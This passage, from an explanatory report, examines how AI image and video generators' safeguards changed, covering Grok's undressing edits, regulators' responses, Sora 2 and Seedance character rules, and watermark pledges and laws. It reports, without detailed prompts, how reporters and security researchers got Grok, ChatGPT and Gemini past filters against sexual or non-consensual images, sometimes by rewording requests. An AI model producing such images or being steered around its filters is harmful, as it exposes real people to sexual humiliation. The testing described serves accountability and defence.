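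That wording is now part of a legal dispute. Virginia argues that X's January statements were "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because users could still make the images through the app and website. X could answer that it had promised nothing about either, and a careful reader might have noticed that. But most people probably thought X had stopped Grok from undressing people, and a fake made in the app can hurt its victim as much as one made on X.

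### Did the January restrictions work?

Reports of ways around the new restriction appeared almost at once, according to TechSpot. A reporter for The Verge then tested Grok with photos of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that Grok removed his clothes in the photos on request, for free, in the app, on the website and in the chatbot interface on X. The website didn't require an account.

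Nine Reuters reporters ran a broader test, using photos of themselves and one another in invented scenarios. Reuters published the results in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* on 3 February 2026, 20 days after X's announcement. Grok still made sexualized images even when the reporters warned that the people in them did not consent. In some cases the reporters had told Grok that the photos showed victims of abuse, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

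These results are more damaging than an ordinary filter failure. A generator usually can't know whether the person in a photo has agreed to an edit, so a company can blame the user for lying. That excuse doesn't apply here because the reporters stated in their prompts that the subjects had not consented. Few real offenders would admit this, so the test doesn't measure how often Grok failed in everyday use. But it does show that better information about consent would not have been enough to make Grok refuse.

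The restrictions did have some effect. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Irish Examiner's version of the Reuters story, noted that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised pictures. This matters to victims because a fake posted publicly under a woman's own photo can humiliate her in front of people she knows.

It also made the remaining problem harder to measure. Researchers could count the images in December because Grok posted them publicly. Nobody outside the company can count pictures made privately in an app, so a fall in public posts could mean that people are making fewer fakes, or that they are making the same number privately. The Reuters test is valuable because it covered more than the public account.

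#### The dress and the hijab

Grok seems to have become stricter by October 2026. Guardian reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked several chatbots to alter a picture of a woman in a hijab, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). Grok and ChatGPT both refused to remove the woman's dress.

Grok then offered a "less explicit version", in which the dress might become underwear. The picture was AI-generated, so the rule X announced in January, which covers "revealing clothing such as bikinis", may not have applied. If the woman had been real, that edit would appear to break the rule. A single exchange isn't enough to tell how often Grok refuses.

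The same test also raised the question of whether such a ban should protect people only from having their bodies exposed, or also from edits such as removing a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok both removed the woman's hijab. ChatGPT said this changed only a head covering, while removing the dress would expose her body. It later acknowledged that for a woman who wears a hijab, exposing her hair can be "a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice". Google's Gemini at first refused, saying it could not alter people's clothing or head coverings without their consent, but produced a picture with her hair uncovered after the reporter changed the request.

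Software can apply a rule based on nudity more easily than one based on consent, because it can detect skin in the picture. But a nudity rule doesn't cover edits that some people would find as degrading as being undressed. Gemini's stated rule was broader and would have protected the woman better, but rewording the request got around it. Google, OpenAI and xAI declined to comment on the test.

### What had regulators done by December 2026?

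Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development" but said it would continue investigating because it still wanted to know what had gone wrong.

Nine months later, Ofcom was still gathering evidence. In a 14 October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it said it would concentrate on whether X had protected people in the UK from illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent. It set aside the question of whether X had kept pornography away from children. Ofcom had found a fault, not directly related to the reports about Grok, that sometimes let accounts without a confirmed adult age see material behind X's age checks. X had fixed it immediately.

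Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom explained in an earlier update that it must first issue a provisional decision and give X a full opportunity to respond. In October, 275 days after opening the case, it had not issued a provisional decision. This procedure protects companies from hasty penalties, but a generator can go through several versions before a regulator rules on the one that caused the harm.

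The European Commission's investigation was also still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle criticised X's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. None of the three annual reports X had published mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have assessed the chatbot, either as part of its own service or as a related system.

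If a company leaves a new tool out of its risk report, the tool's safeguards are harder to check, because the company doesn't have to describe them and a regulator has no written account to compare with what the tool does.

The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and alleges, among other things, that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. Both states rely heavily on news reports, so their lawsuits add little independent confirmation of what those reports found.

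SpaceXSI says that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. The company did act within weeks of the flood, and no filter stops every determined user. But its account doesn't explain every case. The Verge got nude pictures of Swift without asking for nudity, and Grok made sexualised images for the Reuters reporters even when their prompts said the subjects had not consented.

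### Tests of ChatGPT and Google's generators

OpenAI's rule is much stricter than xAI's and its record is better, but specialists have still got past its filters. In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, an AI security company, had run tests in which ChatGPT produced pictures showing AI-generated adults nude and in sexual poses. Mindgard had found in earlier research that people could also use ChatGPT to make nude deepfakes of real people.

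OpenAI said it had fixed that earlier problem. Mindgard's researchers replied that another approach still worked and showed the BBC a new image they had made with it. The BBC also reported that OpenAI had added new safeguards and was still adding more.

The new image proves that the filter could still fail. We can't tell from it how many attempts the researchers needed, or whether an ordinary user could have done the same. OpenAI's repair could still have helped, because the company may have closed one gap properly and left another that somebody without Mindgard's experience might never have found.

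Four months later, *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) reported that researchers had bypassed OpenAI's and Google's filters against nude images. Newer models were reportedly even more vulnerable than older ones.

A newer model could be worse at blocking sexual images of real people even if nobody relaxed its filter. Image generators are getting better at following complicated instructions and at altering a photo while keeping the face recognisable. These improvements help both photographers and people making sexual fakes, so a filter that is no worse than before may have to stop more convincing images and more kinds of request.

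OpenAI's own tests look more reassuring because they showed no significant difference between Images 2.5 and an older model. Both findings could be right, because a company testing a fixed list of prompts can miss a weakness that an attacker finds by adjusting each request after a refusal. For the same reason, we can't tell from OpenAI's score or a successful bypass how many sexual fakes people make with ChatGPT.

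The cases also differ in how much effort the user needed. The evidence against ChatGPT comes from specialists who set out to defeat its protections, while large numbers of ordinary X users made fakes with Grok just by asking for them. A ban that only specialists can get around still prevents a great deal of abuse. It may prevent less once a specialist's method becomes public and other people can copy it, so researchers have good reason to tell the company first and keep the details private.

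### Was the safeguard missing, faulty or removed?

Critics of Grok describe its failure in incompatible ways. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit both that the companies "stripped out" the industry's standard safeguards and that they "declined to implement" them. Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". The result is the same for victims, but the difference matters for judging launch promises. Only removing a safeguard clearly goes back on a commitment, since a company may never have promised one it didn't build.

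The December editing tool seems mostly to have lacked a safeguard. Ordinary requests were enough to undress people, so a basic red-team test before the release should have revealed the problem. The instructions that xAI published for Grok also support this view, since they were a deliberate choice rather than a filter's failure to recognise a picture. According to Virginia's lawsuit, xAI told Grok in them to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage.

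ChatGPT's safeguard was faulty. OpenAI bans sexual images of real people, uses filters to block them and says it fixes the gaps that researchers report. The useful questions are how quickly it fixes each gap and whether the fix still works in the next model.

xAI also loosened its rules on purpose, though not the ban itself. It introduced Spicy mode as a feature, and it extended image generation from paying users in August to everyone in December. Neither decision amounted to permission to make sexual fakes of real people. But each increased the work that the remaining protections had to do, and the company seems to have added little to support them.

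A company can therefore make its ban on non-consensual images much less effective without changing the wording, by allowing nudity in general, accepting photos it used to refuse or giving the tool to more people. The exclusion of uploaded photos was a better indicator of risk than the ban because it was specific, outsiders could test it, and it stopped working in December, just before the flood of non-consensual images.

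The state lawsuits could settle some of what remains unclear about Grok, since courts can order companies to hand over internal records. Those records could show whether xAI tested the editing tool before December and knowingly released it despite seeing that it undressed people, or was negligent and never ran such a test. A rule requiring that test before release could have prevented the negligence.

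## Why did rules on film characters and artists' styles change after launch?

Rules on film characters became stricter after release, while several other safeguards became looser or disappeared. Three days after launching Sora 2, OpenAI promised to tighten its rule on copyrighted characters. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, added filters to its video generator Seedance 2.0 within two months, after Hollywood studios sent it legal threats. The rule on artists' styles fits this pattern less well, because OpenAI blocked imitations of individual living artists but kept promoting the style of a famous film studio.

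### Sora 2: from opt-out to opt-in

On launch day, Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had chosen an opt-out rule for characters in Sora 2 and had told talent agencies and studios how it would work. Under this rule, users could put a character in their videos until its owner objected.

OpenAI refused requests covering all of a studio's or artist's works, so a studio with hundreds of characters could not protect them all with one letter. It expected owners to report specific violations, which in practice made the system closer to a complaints procedure than to a register of objections.

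OpenAI took the opposite approach to faces, allowing living people to appear in Sora 2 only if they had recorded a cameo. Jackson also noted that OpenAI had itself criticised opt-outs for AI training data, saying they posed "significant implementation challenges". OpenAI may have accepted an opt-out for characters because it's easier to block a named character in finished videos than to remove it from a trained model.

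Famous characters soon filled the app, including SpongeBob SquarePants and the cast of *Rick and Morty*, according to Cartoon Brew. It also reported that agencies and studios were urging clients to opt out and that lawyers expected lawsuits if the policy stayed. One of the videos Creative Bloq described showed SpongeBob as a Nazi.

On Friday 3 October, three days after launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised content owners more control over their characters (Free Malaysia Today, *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app*, 2025). His *Sora update #1* described this control as "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", with owners able to keep their characters out of Sora altogether. OpenAI would also share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear.

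Altman gave no date except "soon" and did not say what Sora would do with a character whose owner never replied. This matters most to small owners, who may not know that Sora exists. The comparison with likeness suggests that Sora would block such a character, and Creative Bloq described the result as an opt-in policy. OpenAI's API rules, which barred copyrighted characters from 6 October, also suggest this.

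Some users complained that constant warnings had made Sora practically useless, while others found ways around the new block. Altman had warned that some videos would get through it. These reports are good evidence that OpenAI tightened the rule, but they don't show how often the block worked.

#### Who changed OpenAI's mind?

Private complaints from studios and agencies are more likely to have mattered than public criticism from the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, since OpenAI was already talking to the studios and agencies. The MPA did not publicly criticise Sora 2 until 6 October, according to its *Fostering Responsible Innovation*, three days after Altman promised the change. Its statement can't have caused the promise, though it may have affected how strictly OpenAI carried it out. Altman credited feedback from users, rights holders and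 "other interested groups".

OpenAI also had a business reason to change the rule. Altman hoped that the characters' owners would let users make "interactive fan fiction" with them in return for a share of the revenue. It's hard to persuade an owner to accept such a deal while users are already using the characters without permission. Disney later made an agreement with OpenAI, but it ended when OpenAI closed Sora.

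The studios' objections can't have completely surprised OpenAI, because Altman wrote that the company had spent "a lot of time discussing this before launch". Creative Bloq asked whether OpenAI was releasing products without controls to generate hype, then backing down when it feared legal trouble. There is no direct evidence of such a plan, but OpenAI benefited from the sequence, because downloads surged while famous characters were easiest to make.

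### ByteDance and Seedance

Four months later, ByteDance had a similar but much longer dispute. Its Seedance 2.0 accepted up to nine pictures, three video clips and three sound clips as references per video, so users could show it exactly which character they wanted. A clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting drew 1.7 million views on X, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*.

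| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 0 | ByteDance launches Seedance 2.0 in China; the MPA protests |
| 13 February | 1 | Disney demands that ByteDance stop |
| 15–16 February | 3–4 | ByteDance promises stronger safeguards |
| 20 February | 8 | The MPA sends its own legal demand |
| 16 March | 32 | Two US senators call for ByteDance to shut Seedance down |
| Late March | – | ByteDance begins an international release with new filters |
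| 7 April | 54 | Release reaches the United States |
| 31 July | 169 | ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 |
| 17 August | 186 | ByteDance and the MPA announce an agreement |

Most of the dates up to April come from Atlas Cloud's *Five Studios, Two Senators, One Target* (2026). Atlas Cloud sells access to Seedance, so it has an interest in presenting the model as safe from a shutdown. However, the MPA's account gives the same dates for the launch and its letter. Ynetnews' *China delivers another ‘DeepSeek moment’* dates the launch to 6 February, which would add six days to each count.

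#### Who was copying, ByteDance or its users?

ByteDance first said the videos came from testing before the launch and that an update now prevented the use of real people's likenesses, Ynetnews reported. It later told the BBC that it would "strengthen current safeguards" against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likeness "by users", according to Screen Daily.

The MPA objected to both parts of that promise. It wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to list its specific steps in writing, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The cease-and-desist letter was the MPA's first to a major AI company. Such letters formally demand that the recipient stop doing something, and they often come before a lawsuit.

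The MPA also denied that users were at fault, arguing that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works without consent and released it "without guardrails", according to ArcaMax. ByteDance can present a filter as help for the studios if users are responsible for the copying. If the company is responsible, it must at least block the characters, and the studios could still claim compensation for the training.

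Governments also applied pressure. Japan opened an investigation into possible rights violations, according to the OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026). US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch dismissed ByteDance's February promises as a "delay tactic". They also cited a creator who claimed to have copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents.

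#### What ByteDance changed

ByteDance paused its planned worldwide release of Seedance 2.0 in mid-March, though the Chinese apps stayed open throughout. About two weeks later it began releasing the model abroad through its video editor CapCut, with C2PA metadata and filters for real faces and copyrighted material.

The timing is better evidence of the studios' influence for Seedance 2.0 than for Sora 2. *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (Belanger, 2026) reported that ByteDance promised its changes after receiving letters from Disney and Paramount Skydance. ByteDance also accepted a commercial cost, since the pause delayed its entry into new markets. But the studios, the senators and the Japanese government all complained within the same five weeks, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

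The first filters caught literal requests but missed less direct ones, according to an independent test published in mid-April and cited by Atlas Cloud. Researchers who compared the copyright guardrails of image generators in 2026 found the same weakness.

ByteDance seems to have improved the filters in its next version, Seedance 2.5. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced the model on 31 July. The model accepts up to 30 pictures, ten video clips and ten sound clips in one request, so the filters had more material to check. According to WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, research first reported by Deadline found that the model was "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood material. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, a Russian report on the research, concluded that ByteDance had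 apparently kept its promise.

WorldPing's brief gives no sample size or failure rate, so its headline could be based on 20 direct requests for Darth Vader or on 2,000 requests with many different wordings. Only the second test would show that ByteDance had closed the gap found in April.

The MPA's view provides some further support. In February it called infringement "a feature, not a bug" of Seedance, but it now says ByteDance took its feedback and added new guardrails. After months of attacking the product, the MPA would be unlikely to say this if nothing had changed. However, it also wants to show its members that its campaign worked, and it says it is still looking for violations.

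#### Where do the protections apply?

The agreement of 17 August covers image and video models offered through TikTok, TikTok's US joint venture, CapCut and ByteDance's creative site Dreamina, "among others", according to VideoAge International. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (2026) reports that the companies did not readily share the agreement's details. Outsiders can therefore test Seedance but can't check the results against the agreement's terms.

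It is also unclear how widely the filters apply outside ByteDance's own apps. In the spring, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* described the block on uploaded faces and characters as a CapCut feature, while other companies were selling the same model through an API.

### A studio's style and a living artist's

Copyright generally protects particular works and distinctive characters, but not an artist's style. An illustrator may therefore have no obvious legal claim when a generator imitates a style they spent years developing.

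The best-known dispute began in March 2025, when people used ChatGPT's new image generator to turn photos into scenes resembling the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. After a backlash, OpenAI's engineers had to add guardrails against images in the style of a living artist, Jackson reported, and OpenAI applied the same protection to Sora 2.

OpenAI did not treat the Ghibli style as forbidden. Altman used a Ghibli-style self-portrait as his X profile picture, and six months later OpenAI used the style again in its Sora 2 demonstration. These uses are consistent with the guardrail only if OpenAI distinguishes between a person's style and a studio's.

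There is a reasonable argument for treating a studio's style differently from an individual artist's. Many people create a studio's look together, and other animators have always borrowed from it. A freelance illustrator depends more directly on having a unique style, and a client who can get an imitation by typing the illustrator's name may not hire the illustrator.

But many viewers associate Studio Ghibli's style with one director, Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive when the images spread. A rule that protects his name but leaves the studio's style available gives him very little protection.

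Limiting OpenAI's rule on artists' styles to living artists is odd if the rule is about copyright, because copyright usually lasts for decades after an artist's death. The limit makes more sense as a response to public anger, since living artists can complain and audiences are likely to sympathise. OpenAI may also have thought that imitating working artists was unfair.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit explain the pattern?

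One explanation is that companies tighten a rule when an organised owner can sue and loosen it when the people affected are scattered. Film characters fit this well, as do the protections OpenAI added after complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate and from Bryan Cranston, who had a union's support. By contrast, the people in Sora users' family photos had no organisation to object when OpenAI began accepting an uploader's word that the people pictured had consented.

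Several cases in this history don't fit, however.

| Rule | Who was most affected | Organised and able to sue? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in Sora 2 and Seedance | Film studios | Yes | Tightened |
| Photos of other people in Sora 2 | The people pictured | Mostly not | Loosened |
| Visible watermark in Gemini | Viewers | No | Loosened |
| Cameo controls in Sora 2 | Users who had recorded a cameo | Mostly not | Tightened |
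| Undressing people in photos with Grok on X | The people pictured | Mostly not | Tightened |
| Adult public figures in ChatGPT | Politicians and celebrities | Many were | Loosened |
| Living artists' styles | Individual artists | Mostly not | Tightened |

The cameo controls are a clear exception. OpenAI strengthened them two days after Altman's promise about characters, to benefit ordinary users. These users had no trade association, but the app depended on their faces.

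The people undressed in Grok's images were also scattered, but governments applied pressure on their behalf, as the MPA did for the studios, and X restricted Grok's public account. The governments' pressure seems to have been less effective than the studios', since Grok kept generating sexualised images elsewhere.

Public figures are the opposite kind of exception. Celebrities have lawyers and, in most US states, a right of publicity, yet OpenAI dropped its ban on generating images of them in ChatGPT. Their legal position may be weaker than a studio's, since satire and political comment are strong defences. The exception is partial, because OpenAI blocked depictions of celebrities in Sora 2 unless they had recorded a cameo.

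#### Suing is different from being able to sue

Actual lawsuits explain even less. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. According to Atlas Cloud, the two sides in the first case were still exchanging evidence in July 2026, with no reported ruling on the main question. They were arguing over whether the studios had to hand over every prompt they had ever typed into Midjourney.

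ByteDance, by contrast, added filters even though no studio had sued over Seedance 2.0 by 16 July 2026. Atlas Cloud suggests that the studios were waiting for the Midjourney case to set a precedent, and that formally delivering a lawsuit to a company in China can take months or years. That delay can't be decisive, because Disney, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued MiniMax, another Chinese maker of video generators.

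A threat to sue can change a company's rules faster than a trial because the two sides can still negotiate. ByteDance wanted to release Seedance in the United States, and OpenAI wanted studios to license their characters, so both companies had reason to satisfy Hollywood quickly. Once a lawsuit begins, a company may be reluctant to add a filter if the other side could present it as an admission that the product needed one.

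The cases better fit a broader explanation, that companies tighten a rule when somebody can soon do them more harm than the looser rule is worth. Studios can refuse licences and threaten to sue, governments can ban a product, and users can leave. People who don't know that a video of them exists can't do any of these. But this explanation is hard to disprove, because for almost any change an outsider can find some harm that the company might have wanted to avoid. The table also includes only disputes that attracted attention, so it can't show how often scattered people complained and got nothing.

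Small copyright owners would provide a better test. A web comic's publisher can own its characters as fully as Disney owns Mickey Mouse, but is not a member of the MPA. A researcher could ask Seedance 2.5 for videos of famous film characters and, with the artists' permission, of characters from little-known comics, supplying a reference picture each time so that the model could draw the character. If the filters blocked only the famous characters, the studios' bargaining power would be the more likely explanation, although ByteDance might also be unable to recognise the others. To distinguish between these explanations, the comic artists could register their characters with ByteDance and the researcher could repeat the test.

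## Do signed pledges and laws make safeguards last longer?

A company can drop a safeguard that it announced on its own, as OpenAI did with Sora 2's watermark for Pro subscribers. Signing a pledge with other companies makes dropping the safeguard more embarrassing, and a law can make it expensive. The two main pledges on marking AI media, from 2023 and 2024, were too loosely worded to stop companies from dropping visible watermarks. The law had a clearer effect on at least one company. Google made its visible watermark optional in August 2026 but kept it on wherever the law required one. But many of these laws are so new that nobody knows how strictly governments will enforce them.

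### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies, including Adobe and Stability AI, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The fifth promise was to give users ways to tell whether pictures, video or sound came from AI. Its text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mentions "robust provenance, watermarking, or both".

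The pledge's words "or both" meant that one kind of mark was enough, and it could be hidden. For about two years, OpenAI put only C2PA metadata on its images. When OpenAI and Google later let some users remove the visible watermark, they probably didn't break the pledge, because other marks remained.

The pledge also covered only some models. For the first seven signers, these were models more powerful than any then available, with DALL·E 2 as the benchmark for images. A company could therefore release a weaker generator without marking its pictures and still keep the pledge. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

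#### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signers. The team split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no criteria, using the White House's own wording, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and criterion. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

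On average, companies met 53 percent of the criteria. Marking AI media had the highest average score of the eight promises, 92 percent, but many companies got full marks only because they made no image, video or audio models. The eight companies that did make them averaged about 84 percent. The lowest-scoring promise, protecting the files that contain a model, averaged less than 25 percent.

| Company | All promises | Marking AI media |
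|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 100% |
| Meta | 67% | 100% |
| Adobe | 37% | 100% |
| Stability AI | 37% | 75% (implied by the average) |
| Apple | 13% | 0% |

For these scores, a company got the point if its own publications showed that it had taken a step. The researchers used no press reports or outside tests, so the scores don't measure how well the marks worked. The scores also describe a single date, so they can't show how long a safeguard lasted. OpenAI's full score for marking its content doesn't contradict The Washington Post's finding ten months later that Sora 2 videos from the API had neither C2PA metadata nor a visible watermark.

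An earlier check by MIT Technology Review reached similar conclusions. For the pledge's first anniversary, the magazine asked the seven original signers what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more progress on watermarking and red-team tests than on sharing information and public reporting.

Neither study can show that the pledge caused the progress. Google announced SynthID the month after signing, so it had almost certainly started work before it signed. Six of the eight signers that make image, video or audio models also sit on the steering committee of C2PA, which gives them reasons apart from the pledge to promote its metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most companies with their own models marked their pictures, which suggests that being a large developer may matter more than signing.

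President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew the companies' commitments. The companies had said they intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. It is unclear whether a European law would count, so the commitments have no definite end. No official checks whether the companies follow them.

### The Munich election accord of 2024

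Twenty companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and X, signed an accord on election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. They agreed to adopt "reasonable precautions", according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* now lists 27 signers.

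The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) is weaker on marking than the White House version. The companies promise to support the development of technology that identifies realistic AI images or certifies where content came from. This work "could include" watermarks or signed metadata, so a company could have kept the promise without marking any images.

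The companies committed to the accord only "through 2024", so it had expired before OpenAI released Sora 2, before xAI gave everyone Grok's editing tool and before the 2026 midterms. Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation* called the commitments mostly symbolic and noted that they included no accountability tools.

Even for 2024, it is hard to find a safeguard that existed because of the accord. OpenAI blocked requests for images of the candidates before the US election, but its ban on depicting public figures dated from 2022. A week before the signing, Meta, OpenAI and Google had already announced plans to label AI content with C2PA. X signed, yet by August its users could make fake election pictures with Grok. It isn't clear whether X's signature covered Grok, which was built by xAI, then a separate company.

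### What does the EU's AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world if people use their systems' output in the EU. Article 50 sets different duties for the makers of generators and the people who publish deepfakes, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains.

Article 50 requires makers to put a machine-readable mark in the pictures, video, sound and text that their systems produce. It exempts standard editing and material used only during production, such as unfinished film scenes. It doesn't require a visible watermark.

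People who publish deepfakes must label them with a disclosure that viewers can see or hear by the time they first encounter the content. Publishers can't rely on the generator's hidden mark. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, sound or video that resembles a person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. The people and events don't have to be real, but they must be plausible. For obvious satire or art, the publisher can disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

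But the labelling duty excludes personal use. The Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media in a personal capacity. The duty does cover advertising agencies and people who regularly earn money this way. Most of the X users who had Grok undress women would probably not have had to label the results.

Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but makers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. The maximum fine for large companies is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A large company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €3 billion, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could owe up to €60,000.

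If Article 50 had applied to Sora 2, OpenAI could still have removed the visible watermark for Pro subscribers, but any API videos it supplied in Europe would have needed a machine-readable mark.

#### What the code of practice adds

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible, which leaves companies to work out what is enough. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is more specific. It requires two hidden marks on most files (signed metadata and an invisible watermark) because no single technique meets all four requirements. Companies must also offer a free detector, which must be open to the public if the public may see the content.

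The code is much less vague than the earlier pledges. It uses "will" for required measures and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. It also covers what happens when a company closes. A signer that retires a detector must provide a replacement that still recognises older content. If a company shuts down its own detector without replacing it, it must hand the detector over to the authorities. OpenAI closed Sora without giving the public a tool for identifying its videos.

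The weakest part concerns platforms. The code only encourages signers that run social networks to preserve metadata, which platforms often delete.

Signing is voluntary, and the code adds no duties beyond the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, but they have to show that their own measures are adequate, which gives them a reason to sign that neither earlier pledge offered. The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed by the end of July 2026. On 21 September, xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI were not on the list of signatories.

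OpenAI and Google began putting both required kinds of mark on images in the year before Article 50 took effect, so the approaching law is a plausible cause. But OpenAI had announced a hidden watermark for DALL·E 3 long before that, so it might have combined the marks anyway.

#### A ban on undressing tools

The EU has gone further on sexual images. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law dated 8 July, amended the AI Act. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

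The ban covers tools built for the purpose, but a general image generator is also illegal if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and its maker lacks adequate measures to prevent them reliably. Jarovsky explains that the maker must also be able to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A launch-day filter therefore isn't enough if users later find a way around it that the company doesn't fix.

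This test seems to fit Grok's editing tool in December 2025, when it undressed people in response to ordinary requests. But the ban covers only "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities, so it may not apply to the many pictures that put women in bikinis. It also exempts edits that do not expose more of a person's intimate parts, so it probably does not cover removing a woman's hijab.

### China, California and the Take It Down Act

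Other governments have chosen different people to regulate and different kinds of mark.

| Law | Who has duties | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Generator makers; professional publishers of deepfakes | Hidden marks from makers; visible or audible labels from publishers | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Generator makers, platforms and users | Visible and hidden labels | 1 September 2025 |
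| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of large generators | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detector | 2 August 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images; platforms | No publication without consent; removal within 48 hours | May 2025 for publishers; May 2026 for platforms |

China's rules are the broadest. Makers must put a visible label on content that might mislead the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find, which addresses the gap in the European code. Users can still ask for a copy without the visible label, but the maker must first tell them that they are responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months. This resembles the conditions that some Sora users proposed, and it protects viewers better than just charging $200 a month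 for unmarked videos.

California's law applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. It requires a hidden mark but lets users decide whether to add a visible one. A company that licenses its generator to others must require them by contract to keep the ability to add the hidden mark. If it learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. That could help with apps that resell another company's model. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. California also passed rules requiring large platforms to detect and disclose provenance data starting in January 2027.

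The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't remove them in time. But the Act doesn't require generators to refuse to make these images, so a company could weaken its filter against nude images without breaking it. In Europe, the same change might now make the generator illegal.

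### Google's exception for countries with labelling laws

Google's change of 14 August 2026 is a rare test of whether a law preserves a safeguard. Google's Josh Woodward said that users could turn off the visible watermark "except in countries where it's required by law", Thurrott reported. Google did not list the countries, but its help page for the video tool Flow says the watermark is added automatically for residents of India, South Korea and Vietnam. Search Engine Journal expected the Gemini setting to work similarly in those countries. TechRadar gave China as an example, but the Flow page doesn't mention it.

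The comparison is almost an experiment, because the same company changed the same product everywhere at about the same time. Gemini competed with ChatGPT in both Seoul and Paris, and users in both cities could have complained about the logo. Google gave the law as its reason for treating them differently, and there is no obvious alternative explanation. Without those laws, users in the three countries would probably have got the same choice as everyone else.

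No EU country is on Flow's list. The Act protected only the hidden marks it requires from makers, so Google was free to make the visible watermark optional in Europe, and did so 12 days after Article 50 took effect. The Act is therefore unlikely to explain the watermarks that Ultra subscribers noticed in March, although an adviser on Google's support forum had suggested it did. Google's new setting resembles an optional measure in the EU code, which encourages makers to let users add a visible label "at their own discretion".

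Google's case alone can't show how other companies would behave. Google has staff and revenue in many countries and could lose both in a dispute with a government, while regulators may never contact three people running an app abroad. Keeping a small logo is also easy for Google. It might resist more if a law required it to block a popular feature, or it might withdraw the product from that country instead.

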